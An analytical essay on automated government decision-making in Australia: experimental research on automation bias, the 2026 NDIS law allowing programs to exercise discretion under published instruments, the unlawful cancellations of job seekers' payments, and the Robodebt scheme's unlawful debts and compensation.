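In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), human tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring. Some worked alone, while others saw AI suggestions in forms including plain labels, written reasoning and highlighted text. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions were wrong significantly more often than those who worked alone. The tutors were less easily misled than the online participants. That gives some reason to hope that experienced caseworkers, if the agency still employs them, would do better than the students in most of this research.

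Even a good explanation of why the program refused Pike may not help a clerk judge whether to disagree. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanations. The explanations made people follow the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and the accuracy of people's decisions hardly changed.

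Participants who read the most aggressively persuasive explanations took the longest. This is a problem for measuring thought by time spent, as Australian courts do with ministers. An official could spend longer on a file because a fluent explanation takes time to read, yet be no better able to tell whether the explanation is right.

Giving people a specific mental task may work better than giving them more to read. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People given a prompt about the AI's assumptions judged most accurately whether there were errors. Those given a "what if" prompt did slightly worse than those given no prompt, and combining the two prompts was no better than using the assumptions prompt alone. The idea is promising but unproven, because most of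 the differences were not statistically significant and the advantage of the assumptions prompt was not uniform. Pike's clerk might similarly be shown the question "Does the claimant really have this money to spend?" before the accept button appears.

An experiment now under way should be more directly relevant. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered their plans for *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* in April. They intend to separate three things people tend to lump together as accountability: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. They will measure how much weight people give the advice and how accurate their forecasts are.

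This separation would be useful because the legal proposals differ in the same ways. A deeming clause mainly determines who bears the blame. An override lets someone challenge the output, and the Finnish rules on quality control require someone to monitor performance. If blame had little effect by itself and monitoring had a large one, that would be a good reason to spend less effort on deciding whom to name.

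### Dutch civil servants

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. An exception is work published in 2023 by the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. They asked Dutch participants to make decisions with the help of either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. Participants did follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

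The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The participants again showed no extra deference to the algorithm, and the effect of stereotypes also disappeared. The researchers suggested that the timing mattered, because the experiment took place soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If they are right, the scandal made officials more careful, at least for a while and about that type of error.

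These results don't show that civil servants are immune to automation bias. They compare a computer's advice with a person's, and officials could be too willing to accept both. Pike's clerk might have accepted a colleague's recommendation just as quickly.

In a follow-up design, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat make randomly chosen participants accountable before they decide, which is the timing Lerner and Tetlock found most helpful. The design tests whether this reduces people's tendency to accept advice that fits their stereotypes. It covers the situation of a caseworker, but not of a department head who never sees the advice.

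### When staff almost never disagree

Critics of automated decisions often point out that officials rarely overrule a computer. A standard example is Poland, where job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers on a computer. According to an article published by HIIG, a German research institute on internet and society, a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The system put 2 per cent of people in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. People in profile III could apply for very little help.

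The often-repeated figure that staff changed only about 0.58 per cent of these profiles is unconfirmed. Better evidence, on how staff used the system, is mixed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that for many staff the computer was the ultimate decision-maker. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. As with Skitka's students, a low opinion of the machine evidently didn't stop people from following it.

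Even if the 0.58 per cent were correct, it wouldn't prove that staff were rubber-stamping. Suppose clerks in Pike's department look at 1,000 recommended refusals and change six. If the program made exactly six mistakes, the clerks may have caught them all. If it made 100, they missed at least 94. Nobody can tell which happened without knowing how often the program is wrong.

Researchers have proposed tests that use this extra information. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs that people rely on a system too much. One is that they accept its suggestions more often than it is right. For example, if Polish staff had accepted 99.42 per cent of profiles from a system right 95 per cent of the time, they would have approved at least four wrong profiles in every hundred. Another sign is that people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones.

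In Poland, it's also hard to say what a correct profile would have been. The ministry introduced profiling partly to regain control over how local offices distributed scarce help. A profile was therefore a way of rationing, and no fact about an unemployed person could prove profile III wrong the way a bank statement can prove that a program counted an account twice. Staff who wanted a different result could also have chosen different answers during the interview, and the records would then show no override.

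A high override rate isn't reassuring either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, but about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. If the experimental groups were of equal size, the published percentages imply that the AI was right about 75 per cent of the time, and that 100 typical trials went as follows.

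| | People accepted the advice | People rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 54 | 21 |
| The AI was wrong | 15 | 10 |

People made the right choice in about 64 of the 100 trials, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice. Neither test for excessive reliance would count them as relying too much, because they accepted the advice less often than it was right and accepted correct advice somewhat more often than wrong advice. They still accepted most of the wrong advice. Showing them more detail or explanation changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

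This ability to distinguish is what matters for Pike. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and acting on the difference, as the core of appropriate reliance. An agency can't find out whether its staff can do this by counting overrides. It could plant errors to produce the kind of evidence Green wants, or have experienced officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answer.

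### The Secretary's name

These experiments varied what participants saw, or whether participants expected to explain their own decisions. None tested a deeming clause or compared a program whose outputs the law attributes to a department head with a similar program whose outputs it attributes to nobody. Any conclusion about the Secretary is therefore an inference from people in quite different positions.

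A clause that names the Secretary doesn't make the clerk expect to explain anything, and it was this expectation that helped in the favourable experiments. The clause might even make the clerk less careful, if the clerk reasons that the refusal legally belongs to someone else. This is speculative, but no more so than the idea that the Secretary's name at the bottom of a letter makes the clerk read more carefully.

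Naming the Secretary as the responsible official could improve the Secretary's decisions about whether to launch a program and how thoroughly to test it first. Before the program starts, the Secretary knows that somebody may one day demand an explanation, but not whether it will be a judge, a senator or an ombudsman, or what they will ask. Those are close to the conditions in which accountability improves thinking. By the time anyone asks about Pike, the Secretary has already committed to the program, and the research suggests that the Secretary will then mostly defend it.

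The Secretary could also pass the pressure down. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses intelligence agencies, where analysts may answer to managers for their errors and managers may answer for failing to check. Their superiors can ask about accuracy or about the process the analysts followed. In a welfare department, a worried Secretary might require managers to report how many refusals reviewers had reversed, and the managers might then give clerks fewer files. Naming the Secretary as responsible could therefore eventually affect how long a clerk spends on an invoice.

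But each step depends on somebody choosing to take it, and a deeming clause like section 6A requires none of them. The section was already law in 2022, when the computer began unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments, and the error still lasted more than two years. This one failure shows that the clause is not enough to make someone check, but it can't show what would have happened without the clause. The Secretary would have been responsible for running the department even without section 6A, so it is unclear why the section would make a busy department head more careful than the job already does.

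Comparing an agency's error rate before and after it got a deeming clause can't easily isolate the clause's effect, because parliaments usually pass the clause in order to introduce the program, and either could change the rate. An experiment would separate the two better. Researchers could ask senior officials to approve a program with a hidden fault, tell half of them that the law will treat its decisions as theirs, and count how many in each group ask to see the test results before they sign.

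## Can an official exercise judgment in advance by writing rules?

A department head has the most influence over a program while its rules are still being drafted. The thinking that the law requires might also happen at that stage. An official who can't consider every claim could consider the kinds of claim likely to arrive, decide how to treat each kind, and have a program apply those decisions.

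In *Rogers and Shaw*, a British tribunal accepted a version of this idea for tax notices, which needed only an officer's authority. It is harder to see how an official can be satisfied that a person is in hardship, or exercise a discretion about them, before that person applies. In August 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law based on the assumption that this is sometimes possible.

### What the 2026 law lets a computer do

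The National Disability Insurance Agency runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. The scheme costs more than $50 billion a year. Parliament passed a large package of changes to it on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed the package the next day (NDIS, 2026). It is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026).

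Most of the Act is about eligibility, fraud and prices, but sections 59B to 59E deal with automation. The government explains them clause by clause in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum predates the Senate's amendments of 18 August, but its account of these sections should still hold, because there is nothing about automation in the summary of those amendments in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

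Section 59B lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to act under certain parts of the NDIS Act. Unlike earlier deeming clauses, it expressly covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment, and "a state of mind being formed". The Act calls all of these evaluative determinations.

Section 59C lists the four sections of the Act that a program may use. Three concern claims and payments. The fourth, section 33, deals with what goes into a participant's plan under the older planning rules. According to the memorandum, it is included so that programs can sort supports into groups, a much narrower task than the whole section covers. The minister can add other provisions later by an instrument that parliament can veto. If these involve evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that adding them is appropriate.

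The law then treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action "for all purposes". This is broader than the legal fiction for delegates, which applies only for the purposes of one statute. Section 6A of the social security law left open whether a deemed decision comes with a deemed opinion. The broader wording here, together with the express mention of states of mind, largely settles that question.

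Section 100(5A) of the NDIS Act bars anyone involved in making a decision from personally reviewing it. Because the fiction that the chief executive made the computer program's decisions holds for all purposes, this rule would stop the chief executive from reviewing any of them, despite having had nothing to do with the individual claims. Section 59B(6) therefore lifts the bar for automated decisions.

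That makes sense if the bar exists to stop people defending their own reasoning about a case, since the chief executive had none. But it fits badly with the idea that the chief executive exercised judgment earlier, by approving the rules. In that case the chief executive does have reasoning to defend, and a participant who thinks a rule is wrong would be asking the person who approved it to reconsider it.

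### The word "always"

Before a program can make an evaluative determination, section 59D requires the chief executive to write a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists circumstances and sets the answer for each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the answer should always be the same in those circumstances, and that the instrument is consistent with how the chief executive may decide. The circumstances must also be objective enough for a program to establish whether they exist.

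The chief executive has to publish the proposed instrument on the agency's website seven days before making it, and the final version goes on the federal register. Parliament can veto the minister's instrument but not this one.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel dropped a similar suggestion from its guidance in March 2026, but five months later the idea was law for the NDIS.

The memorandum says that the procedure will not allow "truly discretionary" circumstances to be automated. This seems to contradict section 59B, which expressly allows a program to exercise a discretion, but the two are compatible if many of the cases under a discretionary power are easy. For example, the agency can't pay a claim unless the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but here it depends mostly on a name, a form and a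 date. An official who writes a rule about those in advance loses very little by not seeing the claim.

### A shower stool and eight letters

The memorandum illustrates the procedure with a decision tree. The answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and always no if E, F, G or H is present. Any other case goes to a person. The memorandum doesn't define the letters, but most of them could stand for examples it gives elsewhere.

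| Circumstance | What it could be | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan | Pay |
| B, C, D | Other routine purchases | Pay |
| E | The payment would exceed the funding in the plan | Reject |
| F | The claim comes from someone who isn't allowed to make it | Reject |
| G | The claim is in the wrong form or lacks required information | Reject |
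| H | The claim is late | Reject |
| None of these | | Send to a person |

Suppose Daniel Moss, a fictional participant with multiple sclerosis, buys a shower stool for $140. The stool is on the list, his plan covers bathroom equipment, and he claims the money a week later. Circumstance A applies and the program pays him. A clerk would almost certainly have reached the same answer, and Moss would have little reason to want one to spend longer on his claim.

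Now suppose his bathroom is too narrow for any stool on the list, so he buys another model at the same price. None of the eight circumstances applies, and the program passes the claim to an official, who can take the bathroom into account. So far the tree works as the government says it should.

In a third version, Moss buys a stool that is on the list, but spends most of the next three months in hospital and claims on day 97. The Act cuts the time for making a claim from two years to 90 days, starting on 1 December 2026. A and H both apply to the claim, but they can't both always be followed, so whoever drafts the instrument has to limit A to claims made on time. The program then rejects Moss's claim under H.

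But the bill allowed late claims in exceptional circumstances, and three months in hospital might well qualify. The memorandum describes the time limit as objectively ascertainable, which is true of the date but not of the exception. An official reading the claim could have asked why it was late, but with this version of the tree no official reads it, because the claim fits H exactly.

This is a general weakness of the design. The tree sends a claim to a person if it matches nothing on the list, but not if it matches something and is unusual in a way the list ignores. Circumstance E has the same problem. The agency can pay more than the plan allows when a participant has been the victim of fraud, and the memorandum says a human would "likely" make that decision. But the program's only information may be that the money has run out.

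A careful drafter could deal with this by limiting H to late claims where the claimant has given no reason for the delay. A program can check whether Moss has given a reason, because that is an objective fact. His claim would then go to an official, who would judge whether the reason is good.

Choosing between those two versions of H is an exercise of judgment. The choice affects far more people than any single decision by a clerk, and is made well before Moss's claim. The memorandum sets out the whole process as a flowchart with five decisions, including whether the chief executive has made an instrument and whether its criteria are objective. Only one, whether the case matches the listed circumstances, depends on anything about Moss.

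### If the computer gets it wrong

The chief executive can replace the program's decision if satisfied that it was not "correct or preferable". The new decision can take effect from the day of the old one, so Moss wouldn't lose out because of the delay.

The chief executive could also use the power to replace a mistaken payment with a backdated refusal, although under the memorandum, the chief executive is expected to consider whether the date would harm the person. With a similar power, the tax office could have accepted that Joseph Pintarich's letter was a decision and replaced it, without having to prove what its officer had been thinking.

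However, only the chief executive can use this power, because section 202(2A) forbids delegating any of the automation powers. They are the only powers the Act singles out in this way. The government's reason is that responsibility for automation should rest at the top of the agency. That makes sense for approving a program or an instrument, which happens rarely, but much less sense for correcting individual mistakes. If programs decided all of the roughly 660,000 claims that the agency handles each day and got one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 decisions to replace every day.

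Brennan and colleagues, who criticised the bill in a submission to the Senate in May, expected a backlog. They also pointed out that the chief executive has no duty to consider a request for substitution, so a participant would have to approach the chief executive "as a supplicant". Moss may have other options, since he can complain to the agency and the Act preserves existing rights to merits review. But the Act creates no new review rights, so if an action never carried any, he would depend on the chief executive's goodwill or a court.

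Section 59E contains the safeguards meant to prevent mistakes. The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do. The memorandum's examples include legal checks, system testing and audits. If the law already requires the agency to send someone a notice, the notice must say that a computer took the action. The agency must also publish which provisions it has automated. Its annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong, but need not give the number of wrong actions.

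Breaking the rule about reasonable steps or the one about notices doesn't invalidate the program's decisions. The government argues that participants rely on thousands of automated decisions a day, and one missed test shouldn't put all of them in doubt. I find that fairly convincing for payments, since a participant is unlikely to want a court to find that a year of them was invalid. It is less convincing for rejections. If the agency never tested the program that rejected Moss's claim, he can't win on that ground alone and has to show that something was wrong with the rejection itself.

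He can still do that, because the memorandum says that a program's action may be invalid for other reasons and that judicial review remains available. The protection doesn't seem to extend to section 59D. If a program exercised a discretion without an instrument, or went beyond the instrument, Moss would have a good argument that the Act had never authorised it to act.

### The case for automating claims

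The government's main argument is the volume of claims. The memorandum says that the agency already uses computers for a significant number of its 660,000 daily claims and couldn't process them all by hand. Spending one minute on each claim would take 11,000 hours a day, the full-time work of nearly 1,500 people. A minute isn't long enough to consider much, and at ten minutes a claim the agency would need almost 15,000 people.

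The Act partly gives the agency express authority to process claims the way it already did. That authority applies only from the date the provisions started, whereas Britain's section 103 also applied to the past.

The government also says it has been cautious. It listed only provisions where it was clear how automation would work from start to finish. It left out the age and residency tests for joining the scheme because it hadn't done enough work on them, and it says people would still decide the parts of those decisions that don't rest on objective criteria.

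The published instrument also has advantages, and the government mostly presents it as a safeguard. Claimants can't see a clerk's habits, so if a clerk rejects every late claim without asking why, it could take years for anyone to notice. But a disability organisation could read circumstance H on the register and object to it before it had affected anyone. The chief executive can also take weeks over an instrument, get legal advice and test it on old claims, whereas the minister in *Carrascalao* had 43 minutes to consider two men's visas.

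In practice, though, the chief executive will almost certainly sign something that staff have drafted, much as ministers do. Making the power non-delegable ensures that a particular person signs, but not that this person thinks carefully about what H leaves out.

### What the critics asked for and what they got

Brennan and colleagues accepted that automation could make the NDIS faster and more reliable. They had no objection to a program checking whether someone's name was on a database, but they did object to letting one decide whether someone was at risk of poverty, because fixed categories leave out individual differences and can't accommodate outliers. They thought this was especially serious for people with disabilities, whose needs often don't fit standard categories.

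They would have allowed a computer to exercise a discretion only where this was clearly and unambiguously to the person's benefit. They noticed that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised version includes an approval, the routine equipment purchase in circumstance A above. This improves the explanation, but the agency can still automate rejections.

The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) summarises the amendments. Two of them partly addressed the criticisms.

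| What Brennan and colleagues wanted | What the law does |
|---|---|
| No automated discretion or evaluative judgment, except for someone's clear benefit | Allows both, if the chief executive has made an instrument |
| No power for the minister to add provisions | Keeps the power |
| Power for ordinary officers to replace a wrong decision | Gives the power to the chief executive alone |
| Publication of the rules that programs follow | Requires the chief executive to publish proposed instruments seven days ahead (added in July) |
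| Independent testing of systems, with published error rates | Requires an independent review of all the Act's changes (added in July), but no published error rates |
| An explanation of each automated decision that affects someone's rights | Requires notices to mention the computer, but not to explain its decision |

Seven days is enough time to read an instrument but leaves little time to organise a response, and the memorandum mentions no duty on the chief executive to consider responses. The date of the independent review is also unclear, because the department gives it as 2029 while the memorandum ties it to another review that must begin in October 2027.

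One of the criticisms may have been mistaken. Brennan and colleagues worried that, because the chief executive would count as having made the automated decisions, the bar on self-review would restrict internal review of them. Section 59B(6) resolves that problem, and its numbering suggests it was already in the bill they were reading.

Their worry about what the minister might add is harder to dismiss. The agency plans to start moving participants to a new way of planning on 1 April 2027. Under the model announced in 2025, an assessor interviews the participant with the help of a tool called I-CAN, which produces a support plan and its funding amount. According to Brennan and colleagues, staff could not change the result, only ask for another assessment with different answers. An agency spokesperson said this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments.

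According to the memorandum, the government hasn't yet decided whether or how programs will make decisions under the new planning rules, rather than just help officials with complex calculations. Such help generally needs no authority under section 59B. So the agency may not need an instrument if a program only recommends a plan and an official approves it, even if the official rarely disagrees. Finland's law has a similar gap.

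Brennan and colleagues also cited figures from the tribunal that reviews the agency's decisions. New NDIS cases rose by 77 per cent in 2024–25, and in 73 per cent of cases the decision changed. These figures show, as they argued, how much participants need external review. They are also evidence that the existing process, which involves more human discretion, produced many decisions that were changed on review. As with the aged-care reviews, though, people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most.

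### When "must" became "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework gives some idea of what happens to rules after someone writes them. It sets the consequences for job seekers who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs, and has run on a mostly automated system since 2018. A job seeker who reached its last stage and kept failing to meet requirements lost one week's payment, then two weeks', then the whole payment. After that, they had to wait four weeks and apply again.

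Until April 2022, officials had no choice about whether to reduce or cancel the payment. Section 42AF(2) of the social security law required the Secretary to do one or the other once satisfied that someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. In effect, Parliament had exercised the judgment itself, and the computer system only had to apply it.

The 2022 amendment let officers decide whether to cut the payment at all. If someone had no excuse for missing an appointment but was about to lose their home, the officer could take that into account. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the system had kept applying the old rule.

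The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people under that section before the Secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused such cancellations on 4 July 2024. Another 45 people then lost their payments under a different section before the department paused those cancellations on 24 September. These figures don't show how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an officer had considered their circumstances. But losing the payment was serious for all of them, because even a single job seeker on one of the higher rates received only $836.50 a fortnight, about $140 less than an estimate of the poverty line that the Ombudsman quoted.

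The Ombudsman found that while the law was being drafted, the department's policy and operational teams didn't consult each other enough, and neither did the department and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Both agencies ran quality checks, but these didn't catch the error. Checks can miss this kind of error because a program that cancels payments exactly as its specification requires will pass a check against that specification, even if the law behind it has changed.

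The Act that created the discretion also required DEWR's Secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for the use of technology, to prevent this type of failure. The Secretary had not set it up by August 2025. According to DEWR, the department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after the law changed, and was still considering the responses in late October.

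The rule for cancelling payments came from the old statute and survived because nobody removed it. After April 2022, no official had worked out when cancelling a payment would always be right, so this was not a failed attempt to exercise judgment in advance.

Section 59D might have helped, because the agencies would have needed an instrument to automate the new discretion. Someone would have had to write down when a job seeker should always lose their income, and would probably have noticed that the law now used the word "may". But the agencies would have started writing the instrument only if someone had told the people in charge of the system about the change, and the original failure was that they weren't told.

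An instrument can also stay in force after the judgment it records is out of date. Suppose the NDIS chief executive approves H in 2027, and in 2029 a court takes a more generous view of what counts as exceptional. The program would continue to apply H until someone changed it. The memorandum says there will be continuing monitoring and audits, but it doesn't mention an expiry date after which an instrument would lapse unless the chief executive approved it again. An expiry date would at least make someone reread the instrument.

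### Putting the discretion back

The government has responded in the job seekers' case by involving people in decisions again. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, covered compensation and decisions by the private companies that manage job seekers, and recommended that the department supervise those companies better. In December 2025 the government promised to fund compensation and safeguards to ensure that officials apply discretion properly, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The department began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026.

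Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026. One suspends payments when someone refuses work. The other, under which the 45 people lost their payments, cancels a suspended payment if the person doesn't do what is needed to restore it within four weeks. The Australian Greens objected to restarting a system with such widespread failures (*Employment services “punishment without trial” is back*, 2026).

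Cancellations under section 42AF(2), where the discretion was not exercised, are still paused. The department expects to resume the remaining parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework in early 2027, once it has put safeguards in place. DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* discusses them under the heading "Enhanced human decision making".

That update came out on 4 August 2026, about two weeks before parliament let a computer exercise discretion in the NDIS. An agency could reasonably use people to decide whether to stop someone's only income and a program to decide whether to pay for a shower stool, since the first decision is much more serious. But the test in the NDIS Act is whether the circumstances are objective, not how serious the decision is, and "has failed to attend five appointments" would meet that test.

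Other countries seem to have been more careful about automating penalties. InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* describes a review that compared Australia's framework for job seekers with systems in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None relied heavily on automation, and any automation was mostly for analysing data.

### Judgment or fettering?

A program can't depart from its rules, so an agency that uses one to exercise a discretion would normally be fettering that discretion. The 2026 Act complicates this because it authorises the chief executive to fix some answers in advance.

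The instrument must also be consistent with how the chief executive may decide, and I think this means the blunt version of H was never valid. A chief executive who has a power to accept late claims in exceptional circumstances may not reject all of them without considering whether the circumstances are exceptional. One could argue instead that if the Act allows a rule that always gives the same answer, a program that follows the rule doesn't fetter the chief executive's discretion. But then the requirement of consistency would rule out very little.

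If that view is right, the argument about fettering applies to the instrument rather than to the decision on an individual claim. Moss would argue that the chief executive couldn't properly have been satisfied that late claims *always* deserve rejection. This is easier to prove than what a minister was thinking one evening in December, because the instrument is public and visibly makes no exception. But few people would go to court over $140.

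Legal questions aside, whether a rule can replace judgment depends on what the power is for. Brennan and colleagues quote the Commonwealth Ombudsman's description of discretions as a tool for avoiding the unjust outcomes of applying a provision inflexibly. Exercising a power of that kind through an inflexible rule defeats its purpose. A drafter can provide for hospital stays, fraud and narrow bathrooms, but not for circumstances nobody has thought of yet, which are where an official most needs discretion. But if a power depends on the official being satisfied about a date, the official can exercise it in advance without much loss.

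Approvals and rejections also carry different risks. If A is too generous, the agency pays for some stools it didn't need to buy. If H is too strict, Moss bears the loss and also has to notice the mistake and do something about it. An instrument could therefore approve routine claims automatically and send a claim to a person whenever the claimant gives a reason why the usual answer shouldn't apply. That would be hard to call fettering, because anyone with an unusual case could still put it to an official.

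The government might reply that this would send too many claims to people. That depends largely on how many claims the agency rejects and how many of those claimants would give a reason. In arguing for automating claims, the memorandum gives the number that arrive each day but not the number rejected.

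## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong

A deeming clause is supposed to ensure that somebody answers when a program gets a decision wrong. Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, tested this on a large scale from July 2015 to November 2019. Section 6A, which treats a program's social security decisions as the Secretary's, had been law for 14 years when the government started the scheme.

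Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful. The government wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

### How an average turned into a debt

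The benefits involved depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose Leah Moran, a fictional waiter, earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of a year and claims no benefit. Then the café where she works closes. For the second half she earns nothing, correctly reports this, and receives a benefit of $540 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the first $100 earned in a fortnight doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

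The tax office has a record of $20,800 for the year, which averages $800 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Moran earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None | $540 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | No claim | $190 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $350 |

Thirteen alleged overpayments of $350 add up to a debt of $4,550, although Moran owes nothing. The government could also charge a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to $5,005.

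Suppose another waiter earns the same wages in the same months, but claims the benefit while working and hides the wages. She earned too much to receive any benefit, so she owes all 13 payments, or $7,020. Averaging gives her a debt of $4,550 too. It can't distinguish her case from Moran's because it ignores whether they earned their wages while claiming the benefit.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income is steady. According to Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had a steady income. Carney is a law professor who ruled against the scheme's debts when he sat on the tribunal that reviewed them.

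### Whose debt notice it was

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was normally a reason for an officer to investigate, for instance by getting payslips from the employer. In the scheme's first year, officers still handled the files, though they also relied on average income. An online system took over in 2016. It prompted people to explain the mismatch, and if they didn't, it used their average income to calculate a debt.

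Carney reports that the number of debts rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at the peak. The department designed the process to keep people online and away from its staff, and at one stage it deliberately left its telephone number off the notices. Information Age reported that the royal commission that later investigated the scheme called the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. But adding people back wouldn't have made averaging lawful, and an officer who demanded $4,550 from Moran based on an average would have been just as wrong as the program.

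The law on who made these demands is clearest in a case about a different problem, how to allocate a casual worker's weekly pay to benefit fortnights. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia explained that the Act creates a social security debt as soon as someone receives too much, without anyone having to decide that the debt exists. The Secretary's decision is to send a notice demanding the money. Before sending it, the Secretary must reasonably form the opinion that a debt of a particular amount exists, based on the available information and a correct understanding of the law.

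If an officer sent Moran's notice, the officer was acting as a delegate. If the program sent it, section 6A made it the Secretary's decision. Even if section 6A also supplied a deemed opinion, that opinion would have had no reasonable basis, because an average can't show what she earned in any particular fortnight. Moran didn't owe the $4,550 just because section 6A treated the demand for it as the Secretary's.

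The law attributed Robodebt's demands to the Secretary who headed the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation. A separate department, Human Services, designed and ran the program.

### A warning that disappeared

Social Services had warned against the idea, according to the royal commission's account, which the Federal Court of Australia quotes. In late 2014 the department's lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Human Services officials sent ministers a minute reporting Social Services' advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the minute.

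The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later said no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. It was part of a package the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The royal commission found that Morrison knew the scheme would still use averaging and should have asked why the legal advice seemed to have reversed. It said he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry". None of this depended on the technology. The officials and ministers involved could have stopped the scheme before any program ran, when there were no computer decisions for section 6A to attribute to anybody.

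### What the government paid

The scheme ended after the government conceded Deanna Amato's Federal Court challenge to her debt in November 2019. The court found that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied" that she owed the amount claimed, according to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm*. Victoria Legal Aid (2020) recorded that the government also conceded it had not had enough material to justify the 10 per cent penalty.

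A class action had begun that same month. In 2021 the government settled it for about $112 million, in addition to refunding the money it had taken. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in public administration, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants hadn't seen when they settled. Two claimants applied to appeal against the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official acted unlawfully and knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the harm it would cause. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved this in June 2026. The new compensation is more than four times the original $112 million, and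 the main change between the settlements was the evidence about what officials knew.

The money will still reach only some of the people affected. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered as claimants, fewer than a third of those the government wrongly pursued. Someone who repaid money can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof, or ask for an individual assessment that could award more. Someone who received a demand but never paid has to show that it caused them a loss. The last individual payments are due in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

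### What happened to the officials

No official or minister has to contribute to these payments. The royal commission's report led to separate investigations of individuals, and Information Age reports that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The 12 included two former heads of Human Services.

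Agencies could fine or demote only current employees, so those who had left, including both former heads, faced little beyond a published finding. The royal commission had recommended changing the law to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against people who had left.

It had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, the NACC's inspector found that this decision was flawed because the NACC's commissioner had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The investigation began in April 2025.

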